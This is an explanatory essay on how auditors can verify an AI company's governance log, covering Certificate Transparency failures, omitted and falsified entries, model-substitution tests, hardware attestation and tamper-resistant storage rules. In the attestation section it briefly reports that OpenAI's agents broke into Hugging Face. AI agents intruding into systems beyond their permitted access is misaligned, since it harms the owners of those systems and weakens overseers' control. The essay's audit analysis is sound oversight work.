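| Somebody compromised the private key | 1 | 1 |

The contradictory checkpoints are the most interesting to an auditor because a split view would also produce them. Ayer traces three of the four to operators' mistakes. An operator used a real log's key for a test log in 2016, one botched a recovery in 2017, and one connected a test system to the live data of two logs in 2020. An auditor who finds two conflicting checkpoints from an AI company should look for a test system before alleging fraud.

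Ayer's list of causes doesn't include an operator deliberately rewriting its log. Either no operator has tried or none has been caught. The record therefore shows that these checks are good at finding accidents, and they would probably find clumsy tampering too, since the mathematics is the same. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch an operator who knows which checkpoints outsiders have kept and tampers in ways those checkpoints wouldn't reveal.

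### Entries that nobody noticed

Logging a false certificate publicly helps only if somebody finds it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* that a website owner watching even the smallest sufficient set of logs would have to download about 28 GB a day. Most owners therefore rely on a monitoring service, where they can search for certificates in their own name.

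In October 2018 the researchers searched five such services for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. No complete list existed, so they combined everything the five services returned and measured each service against that. The best service missed 12.6 per cent of the certificates and the worst, Google's, missed 52.3 per cent. The gaps were smaller for less popular sites. Outside the top 5,000, three of the five services missed at most 1.3 per cent.

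Ayer, whose company runs one of the five services, disputes the findings. Kimura (2023) asked the mailing list in *Reliability of Monitors* what could be done about the problem. Ayer replied that the researchers had at first read only the first page of his service's multi-page answers and had counted certificates that no browser would accept. He said they corrected some of this before publication but still used a faulty rule for recognising two forms of the same certificate, and never showed him a valid certificate that his service had missed.

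He has an obvious interest in the matter, but his objections are specific, and the one about matching could affect every figure. If the rule counted one certificate as two, the combined list was too long and all five services looked worse than they were. The list also omits any certificate that all five missed, which would make them look better than they were. The exact percentages therefore deserve little confidence, but the more general finding that no service could guarantee a complete answer has held up better.

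*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer test, run partly by the same researchers. For 52 days in early 2020, they compared the answers of six services and investigated any differences. They found 14 potential design or programming faults. One service, for example, distinguished uppercase from lowercase letters, although browsers don't. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" that Facebook's staff would have missed when they searched for their own name in lowercase.

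One proposal is to add "watchers", programs that put the same question to several monitors and report any disagreement. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers a website owner who discovers a false certificate in use after the monitor he hired did not alert him. It analyses a version of the system with additional receipts that let the owner prove the monitor failed.

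A company can miss unauthorised certificates for its own services even if it sells certificate monitoring, as Cloudflare does. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve such certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a well-known Cloudflare service. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company learned of them from outsiders, around eighteen months after Fina issued the first, and found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

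A program found Yeti's flipped bit much faster because it only had to recompute every hash. To recognise a certificate as unauthorised, someone has to know what the owner authorised. An auditor of governance records should expect the same difference. A program can recompute the example log's hashes every night, but somebody has to read records 4 and 5 to see that the manager approved the model before it had passed an evaluation.

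### Newer designs and logs of software

Ayer blames many of the failures on older logs issuing a receipt at once and adding the certificate later, so that a busy log falls behind or never adds some certificates. He recommends that an operator issue a receipt only after signing and storing a checkpoint that includes the certificate. He also wants operators to keep entries in the tiles that Cox described, because databases are harder to repair. A newer standard for reading logs, static-ct-api, works this way, and a program called Sunlight adds a lock that detects when two logs share a key. Ayer, who co-maintains static-ct-api, estimates that his recommendations would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

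A company with a handful of governance records a month has no reason to delay adding them to the log. Its software should tell the manager that an approval is on file only after a checkpoint covers that approval.

Certificate Transparency is still expanding. DigiCert told its customers that Chrome's rules required authorities to log every public certificate, including test certificates, by 15 June 2026. But old logs are also being shut down. In May 2026, DigiCert announced that it would switch off several expired logs (Roos, 2026). A public archive already had copies of some of them, and Filippo Valsorda asked Roos to send it the rest. Outsiders may need an AI company's log after the company has lost interest in keeping it, so they should have a copy well before anyone announces a closure.

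The same technique now covers software. Sigstore, a project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor. After the Yeti incident, its developers discussed whether a flipped bit could destroy their log too. haydentherapper concluded in *Handing random bitflips* that the exact fault was specific to certificate logs, which extract part of each certificate before they hash it. Some developers log signatures on AI models in a similar way, and Apple publishes a log of the software for Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests.

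If the example company's model were in such a log, the auditor could confirm part of record 6 by comparing the deployed model's hash with the public entry. The entry would identify the model's files, but it wouldn't show that the model had failed an evaluation on 9 March or that a manager had approved it anyway.

### What a private governance log lacks

The calculations apply unchanged. An auditor can read all eight records of the example log in a few minutes, whereas the website owner in Li and colleagues' paper faced 28 GB of data a day.

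A public log's readers are harder to replace. Three separate parties reported Yeti's flipped bit within about a day because they were all downloading the log anyway. Only the regulator, the auditor and perhaps a few customers will see an AI company's log, and if none of them recomputes it between annual audits, a fault can go unnoticed for a year. Certificate authorities also keep private logs of their own work, where faults can go unnoticed too. *Certainly* (djeffery, 2026) reports that the certificate authority Certainly lost some or all of the audit entries for 5,868 certificates because it issued them too quickly for its logging system during a test in April. The gap was found during the annual audit.

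Website owners also know which certificates they ordered, so they can recognise a false one without the authority's help. Most readers of a governance log lack this kind of knowledge. A customer who reads that the example model passed an evaluation on 24 March has no independent knowledge of the test. However, a customer who was harmed by the incident of 5 May may be able to recognise a false entry about it, as a website owner can with a certificate.

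Certificate Transparency's standard formats also make auditing easier. Every certificate has its start date in the same place, so volunteers could write one program to check the dates on certificates from all authorities. If each AI company invents its own format for evaluation results, auditors will have to write a new program for each company.

The hardest part of certificate logging to reproduce is the browser's enforcement. Certificate authorities log their certificates before anyone has accused them of anything, because browsers reject certificates that aren't logged. A large customer could copy this by refusing to run any model version whose deployment record lacks a receipt from an outside log. The example company would then have to log record 6 before it could sell the model to that customer. The rule wouldn't make the company log record 7, because the model works just as well if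 nobody reports the incident.

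## Events left out of the log and entries false when written

Suppose the incident happens on 5 May and nobody at the example company records it. The suspension of 6 May then becomes record 7. The company hashes and signs it, timestamps it that night, and sends the new checkpoint to five witnesses, who all sign. In October the auditor runs the checks described earlier, and they all pass. The chain is intact, the October checkpoint extends the March one, and every outsider holds the same seven records.

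A more sophisticated check of the log wouldn't reveal the omitted incident. Suppose a second company's model had no incident, and the company suspended it on 6 May as a precaution. Its log could be byte-for-byte identical to the first company's. Any calculation on the log would then give the same result for both, so the auditor couldn't use it to determine which company had left something out. Record 5 has the same problem. If an employee enters a pass on 24 March without running the evaluation, the log is identical to the one a real pass would have produced.

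The auditor therefore needs evidence that differs between the two companies, such as a customer's complaint or a bill for computing time.

### What contiguous numbers show

Kamimura makes a stronger claim for hash trees. In his framework, auditors should be able to prove that they have received all the records, "not just a selected subset". With ordinary logs, he writes, auditors can't tell a period in which nothing happened from one whose events somebody deleted. He proposes inclusion and consistency proofs, sequence numbers, and commitments held outside the company to solve this.

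Record numbers and hashes can expose the deletion of a record that an outsider's checkpoint already covers, but not an incident that nobody recorded, because that incident never had a number or a hash.

The completeness claim is therefore true of numbered records covered by an outside checkpoint, but not of events. Kamimura defines completeness in terms of records, then explains its importance by referring to periods in which "no events occurred". An auditor who is told that a log is provably complete should ask what its numbering covers.

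His suggestion to allow UUID v7 identifiers in place of consecutive numbers is an even weaker way to detect gaps. These identifiers consist mainly of the time in milliseconds and some random bits. They sort in order of creation, but nobody can work out from one what the next should be, so removing one leaves no visible gap.

### Tracing outside events into the log

Financial auditors look for both omissions and false entries by testing accounts in two directions. Tracing starts with something outside the accounts, such as a delivery note, and looks for the matching entry. Vouching starts with an entry and looks for outside proof of it. Only tracing can find an omission, because vouching starts from entries that already exist.

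For a governance log, the auditor can trace from several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who should supply it | What the log should contain | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts for complaints | The customers | An incident, or a reason for rejecting the complaint | Harm that no customer noticed |
| Cloud bills | The cloud provider | An evaluation or training run for each large block of computing | What the computing was for |
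| Regulatory filings | The regulator | Every incident the company reported | Incidents too small to report |
| Archived public statements | A web archive | Every release, test or outage the company announced | Anything the company kept quiet |
| Interviews | Current and former staff, separately | The tests and incidents they remember | What they have forgotten or fear to mention |

If the company chooses which complaints the auditor sees, it can leave the same incident out of both the log and the complaints. The auditor should write directly to customers instead. Financial auditors write directly to a client's bank for the same reason.

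In the example, a customer might produce an email of 5 May in which the company acknowledges a complaint about the model. The log has no entries between the deployment of 26 March and the suspension of 6 May. The complaint may have been groundless, so the gap doesn't prove concealment, but the auditor can now ask why the log doesn't mention it. The auditor should have agreed with the company beforehand on what counts as an incident, or the company will reply that the complaint wasn't one. Reilly's definition is usefully broad, since it includes any event with an actual or suspected harmful effect on people, data or the operator.

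Reilly's privacy rules make it harder to match complaints to log entries. An incident record must describe the kind and scale of the harm without identifying anyone affected. It can't contain even a hash of a name, since somebody might guess the name behind it. These rules are sensible, but they prevent the auditor from searching the log for the customer who complained. He has to match the date, the system and the type of harm instead, and may need to see the company's confidential case file when two complaints arrived on the same day.

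An auditor can use cloud bills to catch a company that repeats an evaluation until it passes. Suppose the provider's bill shows four similar bursts of computing, on 9, 13, 18 and 24 March, but the log has evaluations only for the first and last. The other two could have been other work, but the company should be able to say what it was. A company with its own data centre has no such bill, so the auditor would have to rely on the company's scheduling records, which are much weaker evidence.

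Before showing interviewees the log, the auditor should ask them to list the evaluations they ran in March. Someone who has just read the log will tend to remember what is in it.

### How many events to trace

Suppose a fraction *f* of the outside events is missing from the log, and the auditor traces *n* events chosen at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *f* of being in the log, so the probability of finding at least one omission is

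1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For a 95 per cent chance of finding an omission, the auditor has to trace this many events:

| Share of events missing | Events to trace |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of 299 is likely to show that a company regularly leaves events out of its log, but unlikely to reveal a single omission. If customers made 10,000 complaints and the company left out only the worst one, an auditor who traced 299 of them would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. The auditor would have to trace 9,500 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

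A random sample is therefore unlikely to reveal a single disaster that a company wants to hide. The auditor should trace every serious complaint, regulatory filing and public statement, and sample only the routine items that remain. At a company as small as the one in the example, the auditor may be able to trace everything.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every omission he comes across. If he accepts a false explanation half the time, the chance of catching a company that omits 1 per cent of events falls from 95 to 78 per cent. The sample covers only events on the outside list, so it provides no evidence about incidents that nobody complained about. If all 299 sampled complaints turn up in the log, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 1 per cent of the 10,000 complaints on the list are missing, but that could still be almost 100 complaints.

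### Vouching for what the log contains

For record 5, the auditor asks for evidence that would have been hard for the company to create alone after the event, because a summary on the company's letterhead adds almost no support to the record. This evidence might be the cloud provider's usage records for 24 March, an invoice from an outside testing firm, or the model's raw answers with a timestamp from that day.

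The raw test answers are worth asking for even without a timestamp, because inventing several hundred plausible answers is more work than typing "pass". The auditor can also score them again, which could catch a pass that the company entered in good faith under a lenient standard.

The sampling formula works here too, with *f* as the share of entries that are false, but it has the same weakness. The auditor should check every deployment approval and every passed safety evaluation against supporting evidence before sampling the other entries.

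Vouching can confirm an entry that still misleads its readers. Reilly's format has a field for a system's risk class, and he cautions that it contains the operator's own classification under a named scheme, which may not be the right one. An auditor can establish that the company classified a chatbot as low-risk on a certain day and still disagree with the classification. Similarly, Record 4 may accurately state that the manager approved deployment, but the auditor would have to ask him whether he knew about the failed evaluation.

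### Gates and receipts

An auditor who traces events in October finds omissions months after they happen. A recording gate, a program that logs every action of a certain kind before letting it proceed, makes some omissions less likely. The example company's servers could be set up not to load a model until the gate had logged its approval and deployment, so the model couldn't run without records 4 and 6.

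*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI, a prototype that checks each request to an AI system against a written policy, stores hashes and a few details of the decision, and returns a signed receipt. The receipt identifies the request and the stored record, gives the record's number, and states whether the record had been written to disk. A client who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the record and an inclusion proof.

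Beshane's guarantees don't cover programs that bypass the gate. The prototype also doesn't check the model or the time that the caller reports. An auditor of a company with a gate should therefore look for ways to start a model that bypass it. He can ask which accounts can start a model on the company's servers, and compare the cloud provider's list of running machines with the deployments in the log.

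Incidents happen without approval, so a gate can't require a record before one occurs, but it can force a record soon afterwards. For example, if engineers can't suspend a model without entering a reason, then suspending it on 6 May because of an incident on 5 May requires someone to write something about the incident.

The company can also give receipts to people who report problems, as certificate logs do for certificates. When a customer reports the incident on 5 May, the company's system immediately adds the report to the log and returns a receipt with the number 7. The company may later decide that the report was mistaken and log that too, but it can't claim that it never received the report. If the company refuses to issue a receipt, the customer can tell the auditor. The auditor can collect the receipts that customers have kept and ask the company for an inclusion proof for each.

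### Completeness attestations

Reilly's own answer to omission is a signed statement that the company adds to the log at least once a quarter, and again whenever its scope changes. He calls it a register completeness attestation. It contains:

- the legal entities, business units, technical environments and purchasing channels that the log covers;
- the method by which the company looks for AI systems there;
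- the period in question;
- any gaps that the company knows about;
- the number of active systems, tied to a particular checkpoint;
- the role of the person who makes the statement.

A signed statement of what the log covers commits the company to a boundary and a method before anyone knows what will go wrong, although Reilly writes that this "does not detect the omission". Suppose the company attests on 30 June that the log covers every model its customers can reach, and that it finds them by reviewing payments to suppliers. In October the auditor discovers another chatbot, which the marketing department had been paying for since April. The company either didn't carry out the review or left out something the review found. Both are more serious than forgetting, and because the company signed the statement, it can't claim that marketing was never supposed to be included.

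A company may give "self-declaration only" as its method, meaning that staff register a system if they think of it. Reilly accepts this as valid but tells readers to treat it as weak evidence. He doesn't address a company that lists so many known gaps that no omission could contradict the statement. An auditor should read a long list of gaps as a description of how little the log covers.

The attestation counts systems, but the same form would work for incidents and evaluations, which matter at least as much to the auditor of an AI company. The company would name the support queues, monitoring alerts and staff reports that feed the log, and state how many reports arrived and how many it judged to be incidents. The auditor could compare these totals with outside evidence before tracing individual events. If the company attests to 40 complaints between April and June and the auditor has already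 collected 55 from customers for the same period, the auditor can tell that the count is wrong without knowing which complaints are missing.

### Records lost by accident

Some records go missing without anyone wishing to hide them. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured what happened when several programs added records to one log at the same time:

| Programs writing at once | Records lost |
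|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Another 12 lines came out damaged. The same system had recorded everything when it handled one action at a time, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the fault. Jing then made each program lock the file, write its record in a single operation and wait for the disk. After that, no records went missing in five repetitions with one, two, four or eight programs, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. He also found that the log-reading software silently skipped damaged lines, so only a separate check would have revealed them.

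These percentages come from one log on one Windows computer and won't carry over to other systems. But the mistake is easy to make, and an auditor can test for it by asking the company to set up a copy of its logging system, having eight programs send it 1,000 test events each, and counting what arrives. The auditor shouldn't rely on gaps in the numbering to reveal such losses in the real log, because the software may number only the records it saves.

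A crash can also destroy a record if the software confirms an action before saving the evidence of it. Beshane designed RuntimeGuard-AI to address this problem and measured how much avoiding it slows the system. With four parallel workers on an Apple M4 Pro, the prototype handled about 27,200 requests a second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds, when it didn't wait for the disk. When it waited for each record to be saved, it handled about 240 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. The prototype marks each receipt to show whether it waited, so a client can tell whether the record would have survived a crash.

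That slowdown would be a serious problem for a service that answers thousands of requests a second, but it makes no difference to a log that gains eight records in two months. An auditor can therefore reasonably insist that the company wait for the disk each time it adds a record. But the mark on the receipt refers only to the company's own disk. Beshane doesn't claim that the record exists anywhere else, or that the company couldn't replace the disk with an older copy.

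When RuntimeGuard-AI restarts after a crash, it discards the last record if it was only half written, but refuses to continue if a complete record is damaged or a record number is missing. If a write fails while the system is running, it stops, because carrying on would leave a gap that it would later have to hide or reject. In Beshane's own test on a single machine, checking and reading back 100,000 records took 961 milliseconds. He acknowledges that the released software didn't reproduce the performance claims in his previous paper on the system, and this version claims much less.

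Accidental losses matter to the auditor because a company whose log is known to lose records can blame the software for any omission, including a deliberate one.

### Repeating an evaluation

The most direct way to test record 5 is to run the evaluation again. The auditor needs the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), the test questions, the settings and the scoring rule. He can check that the company has given him the right files if record 5 contains hashes of them all, whereas a record with only the name of the test would let the company supply easier questions.

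Two accurately reported runs of the same tests rarely give identical results, because a model's wording is usually partly random. Suppose the company reported 2 failures in 400 tests and the auditor gets 14 in 400. If the failure rate were the same in both runs, a split of the 16 failures at least this favourable to the company would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. If the auditor had got 4 failures, he would have no reason to doubt the record.

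A good match shows that the model can pass the test, but an employee who entered a pass without testing may have guessed right. To confirm that someone ran the test on 24 March, the auditor still needs the usage records or the raw answers. A poor match doesn't prove that somebody lied, because the software that runs the model may have changed since March. The auditor should try to reproduce the original set-up before drawing conclusions.

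The new test also says nothing about customers' experience if the company gave the auditor one model and gave its customers another.

### Which model the company serves

In record 6, the company states which model it deployed on 26 March, but it might have logged the version with the mitigation while leaving the old one on its servers. Most research on detecting this kind of substitution concerns companies that resell access to AI models, which have a different motive. They can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for.

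*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the question as a statistical test of whether the answers have the same distribution as those of the model named. Several obvious methods did badly. Asking a model to identify itself produced at most the name of its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could make the answer false. In earlier work, programs that classify text by its style had told different models apart about 98 per cent of the time. But the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, when Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed versions of themselves.

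The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are stronger evidence, but four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 didn't release them. A provider can also learn to recognise test questions and send only those to the right model. An auditor should therefore write new questions and send them from ordinary customer accounts.

A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), needs only the text of the answers, together with the weights of the model that the company claims to serve. The auditor runs the claimed model on his own computer and measures how surprising it finds each answer. For the word (strictly, the fragment of a word) at position *t*, let *s*ₜ be minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. Let *H*ₜ be the average value of *s*ₜ that the model would expect at that point, and *σ*ₜ² its variance. The score for the whole answer is

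*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²).

The score should be near zero if the claimed model wrote the answer. A different model's answer will probably contain some words that the claimed model would be unlikely to produce, and these raise the score.

Honest providers also differ, for example in how much randomness they allow or what standing instructions they give the model. These differences shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first adjusts the randomness setting until the scores balance around zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The auditor compares this count with a threshold, which comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the least favourable result.

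In simulated audits of 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a cheaper or older model answered a tenth of the requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing. But at the 6.9 per cent rate, an auditor who ran the test every month would probably flag an honest company wrongly within a year, so a single alarm is a reason to test again.

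The three exceptions are more worrying for an auditor of record 6, because they all involved the previous release of the same model at the same size, which is what a company would be serving if it had quietly skipped an update. In one of them, with ordinary user settings, the test never detected the old release when it answered one request in ten, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when it answered one in four. The main experiments didn't test higher shares. A company that gave everyone the old version might not be easier to catch, because the method deliberately discounts whatever all the answers have in common.

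Other methods don't need the model's weights and instead compare the suspect service with one that the auditor trusts. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the right model gives stable answers and a cheaper one often gives different answers. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. By the sampling formula, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 per cent. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also identifies the substitute and estimates how many requests it answers, if the auditor also has trusted access to the likely candidates.

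These comparisons work well for auditing a reseller, because the auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference. When the developer is under audit, that service is in doubt, so the auditor needs either the model's weights or answers collected from the model when its identity was certain, such as during an earlier outside evaluation.

All these tests cover the service only on the day they are run, but an auditor in October may want to know which model served customers on 5 May. Since *API-TAIL* needs only text, he could in principle apply it to conversations that customers saved in May, but he would need a couple of hundred, and nobody seems to have tried this.

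### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce signed evidence of the software they are running, which could support records 5 and 6 from the moment the company writes them. This is called attestation, and it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor.
2. When a protected program starts, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement.
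4. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public keys and compares the measurement with the expected value.
5. The person who relies on the result, here the auditor, decides whether to accept the verifier's verdict.

TRACE, a draft specification for AI agents, puts such evidence into a standard record. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (Linux Foundation, 2026). The Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026. The example record on the project's page contains a hash of the model's weights, the measurement of the software, a hash of the policy in force, the number of tool calls the agent made and a hash of the transcript, the verifier's verdict, and a link to a public log. Version 0.1 works with certain Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, and its developers warn that the format may still change.

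After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OPAQUE argued that written policies don't prove which controls stayed in force (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). The argument is sound, but OPAQUE sells the technology it recommends as the solution.

The example company could run its evaluation software in protected memory, where the software would load the weights, run the tests and sign the result. An employee could no longer type "pass" into record 5, because the auditor would expect a signature from a measured program. This is the only method in this section that could prove, without a human witness, that the test took place.

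The auditor has to trust several new parties, including the chip's manufacturer to have kept its keys safe and the verifier to be honest. The IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026), another draft, leaves the person relying on the evidence to decide which verifiers to believe, and notes that different kinds of protected hardware may deserve different levels of confidence.

Someone also has to read the program. AMD's protection, for example, stops a cloud provider's administrators from looking into a customer's memory, but the auditor is checking the customer, the AI company that wrote the software. A measurement is a hash showing that a particular program ran. If that program reports a pass whatever the model does, the hardware will still sign the pass. The auditor therefore needs the source code and a way to confirm that it produces the program with that hash.

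Most attestation systems check software only when it starts, according to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, so an attacker could alter a program after it passes the check. A processor can also measure only what runs on its own machine, so if an agent calls a model on somebody else's servers, the hash of the model's weights in the agent's TRACE record is just a statement by the operator unless those servers supply their own attestation.

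With all of this in place, the auditor could be fairly sure that the model passed the test on 24 March. But the company might also have run the same test on unprotected machines on 13 and 18 March, seen the model fail both times, and left both runs out of the log, in which case the cloud bill may be the only trace of them.

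## Detecting tampering compared with preventing it

Suppose the company deletes record 7, the incident report, in September and renumbers the suspension as record 7. In October the auditor asks a witness for its latest checkpoint, which covers eight records. The company's log has only seven, so the auditor can prove that the log has changed. But the checkpoint contains only a length and a hash, so he can't learn from it what the incident was, whom it harmed or what the engineers knew.

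Someone who checks a tamper-evident log can detect whether records have been altered or deleted. A tamper-resistant log makes those changes hard or impossible to make in the first place. *AuditWeave* claims only tamper-evidence for its hash chain. Hashes and signatures alone can't make a log tamper-resistant, because they don't stop anyone from erasing a disk.

### Why Crosby and Wallach aimed for detection

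Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest logger from destroying or altering records it holds. The example company owns the disks, employs the administrators and can physically destroy the server. To detect tampering, an outsider only has to keep old checkpoints and compare the log with them.

The idea is old in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's classic list of design principles includes the principle that a system that cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* applies the list to AI agents.

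Detection works only if someone checks the log, whereas a good lock protects a record even when nobody checks. Crosby and Wallach therefore count the work of auditing as part of the work of running the log. They imagine independent accounting firms running auditing systems against their corporate customers' log servers. An AI company's auditor could run a small program at its own office that fetches the newest checkpoint every night and requests a consistency proof.

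A lock has the opposite weakness. If somebody gets past it, the lock itself may show no sign, and people who trust it have little reason to check.

### Preventive measures and who can defeat them

| Measure | What it makes harder | Who can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Overwriting or deleting a stored record | An administrator who can lift the lock, or a company that presents a different store |
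| Separate custody of the signing key | Re-signing an altered log | The custodian, or a manager who gives the custodian orders |
| Approval by several people | A change by one employee | The approvers together, or whoever maintains the approval software |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Copying a key or resetting a counter | Someone with skill and enough time alone with the device, or its manufacturer |

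**Write-once storage** originally meant optical disks that a drive could write only once, though a company could still destroy a disk or replace it with a new one. Today it usually means ordinary disks with software that refuses to overwrite or delete a record before a set date. Storage products often have a lenient mode, in which administrators with special permission can lift the lock, and a strict mode, in which no customer account can. The auditor should ask which mode the company uses and who runs the storage. If the company runs it on its own servers, an employee with access to the disks can bypass even the strict mode. If a cloud provider runs it, the company can't reach the disks but may be able to delete the records by closing the account.

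Neither mode stops the company from renting new storage, writing a false log there and locking it. The lock would then protect the false records.

Crosby and Wallach's tree suits write-once storage because the hash of a full group never changes. The logger can write records and finished hashes in a fixed order and never has to alter them.

**Separate custody of the signing key** means the people who run the database can't sign checkpoints. An administrator who rewrites record 2 has to persuade the custodian to sign seven new hashes. But a custodian who signs whatever arrives adds no protection, and one in the company's legal department may have to follow its managers' orders. An outside custodian who also remembers the last checkpoint and refuses to sign one that contradicts it acts as a witness.

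**Requiring several approvers** can prevent tampering effectively if they decide independently. If one employee in ten would help to falsify a record, the chance that three independent approvers all would is one in a thousand. But they work for the same company, and if a manager tells them that the lawyers want a record replaced, all three may agree for the same reason. One approver from outside would help more than several additional employees. The company should require approval only for changing or deleting records, because if adding them also required approval, an approver could keep an incident out of the log by refusing.

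Tamper-resistant hardware can hold the signing key and a counter, and reject requests to sign a second checkpoint for the same log length. Crosby and Wallach say that their design could use such a device as an auditor, but they prefer not to depend on one because the log would then be only as secure as the device is against an attacker with complete physical access. An AI company has that access to its own machines for years. It could also buy a second device and start another log.

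These measures are still useful, since a lone employee or an intruder usually can't give the custodian orders or replace the storage. They also reduce accidents, which checkpoints can only reveal afterwards.

### Checking a hash and checking a setting

An auditor can recompute a hash on his own laptop, and the result doesn't depend on who gave him the data. He can't check a storage setting this way, because it is on a machine he doesn't control. If the company shows him a screen in October on which the write-once lock is on, he is relying on the company's software to report the setting correctly. Even if the screen is accurate, it shows only the setting in October. An administrator could have switched the lock off in June, deleted a record and switched the lock back on.

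The auditor can ask the company to try to delete a test record while he watches. If the deletion fails, he knows the lock works for that record and that account on that day. But another administrator may have wider permissions, and the real log may be stored elsewhere.

An independent storage provider can supply better evidence, such as the date the lock began and a history of changes to it. The auditor then trusts the provider instead of the company, which is an improvement, but he still can't repeat the check himself. Similarly, he can verify three approvers' signatures on a deletion, but not whether any of them felt free to refuse.

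### Copies the company can't reach

Keeping independent copies is the one preventive measure an outsider can confirm, because he can check that he has a copy. If a regulator receives a copy of the whole log on 6 May and the company later deletes record 7 from every machine it owns, the auditor can still read that record in the regulator's copy. Crosby and Wallach do not include replication in their design, but they recommend it for keeping records available.

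A checkpoint also lets the auditor check that the copy is genuine. Someone who dislikes the company could invent an incident and claim to have found it in an old copy of the log. The auditor recomputes the copy's top hash and compares it with the one the company signed on 6 May. If they match, the copy is genuine, so he needs only one surviving copy and doesn't have to trust the person who kept it.

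A copy counts as independent only if nobody at the company can alter or delete it. A nightly backup in another city protects the log from a fire, but an administrator who deletes a record from the log may also have the password to the backup.

The copy must also contain what the auditor will want to read. Under Reilly's rules, an archive's copy of record 7 might show that the record had a field called "cause" without showing the cause. The rules do let the company reveal fields to a named recipient in a signed response, so it could reveal them to the regulator on the day of each incident, before it has any reason to regret what it wrote.

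### Rule 17a-4 for American brokers

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) long relied on preventing tampering. It covers the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. In 1997 the SEC added provisions that required firms to keep electronic records exclusively in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC mainly had optical disks in mind. In 2003 it accepted other storage in which a combination of hardware and software prevented overwriting, and in 2019 it accepted software alone.

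The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) introduced an alternative to write-once storage, which firms may still use. A firm may now keep records on a system that allows changes, if the system also keeps a time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion, records who was responsible, if anyone, and can re-create the original. Under such a rule, the example company could change record 2 from a failure to a pass, but its system would have to be able to re-create the original record of the failure.

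The SEC's main reason was that many firms were running a second system just to satisfy the rule. They did their daily work on live systems and copied the records to write-once storage, which was harder to search. Even SEC staff typically accepted records from the live systems, and asked for the write-once copies only when they suspected someone had altered the records.

Cost was another consideration:

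| System for a large firm | Cost to build | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once | $10 million | $1.2 million |
| Audit trail | $1 million | $120,000 |

The write-once figures came from trade associations that had petitioned the SEC to relax the rule, so they may be too high. The SEC expected only about 100 firms to build a new audit-trail system, because most of the larger firms could adapt their existing systems and most of the smaller ones would carry on as before.

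Some in the industry thought the amendment was still too strict. They complained that the audit trail requirement dictated a particular technology, and wanted a general duty to have "appropriate systems and controls", like the one the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had adopted for derivatives firms. The SEC replied that its requirement has a specific outcome that can be tested, because a firm either can or can't produce the original of a record that somebody changed. This argument is a good one and applies equally to AI companies. An auditor can test whether a company can reproduce the first version of record 2, but it is much harder to test whether the company's controls are appropriate.

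Firms also objected that they couldn't always reproduce every intermediate version of a record. The SEC removed that requirement and explained that the trail applies only to final records. This would leave a serious gap in a governance log, because an employee could enter a failure as a draft of record 5 on 24 March and change it to a pass before making it final, and the trail would begin with the pass.

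Other critics worried that outsiders would lose access to the records. The old rule required each firm that kept its records only electronically to engage a third party who could access them and would download them for regulators if the firm didn't. The SEC proposed giving this job to a senior officer of the firm, partly because outside access exposes client data to leaks and cyberattacks. NCC Group, a security company, objected that an independent route to the records gives firms a reason to cooperate from the start. The SEC compromised by letting each firm choose between an executive and an unaffiliated third party. An executive is a poor substitute for the third party when an auditor suspects the firm itself.

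The amendment also removed the requirement that the firm, its storage vendor or another expert state that the storage met the rule's conditions. That statement was weak evidence because regulators had to take it on trust.

According to the SEC, the audit trail is designed to protect records just as well as write-once storage does. This is plausible if a clerk alters a trade record, but less so if the firm itself is dishonest, because the firm also runs the system that keeps the trail. The rule doesn't require anyone outside the firm to hold a hash of the trail. The backup that the rule requires doesn't solve the problem either, because it is meant to keep records available after a power cut or a natural disaster, and the firm may control both copies.

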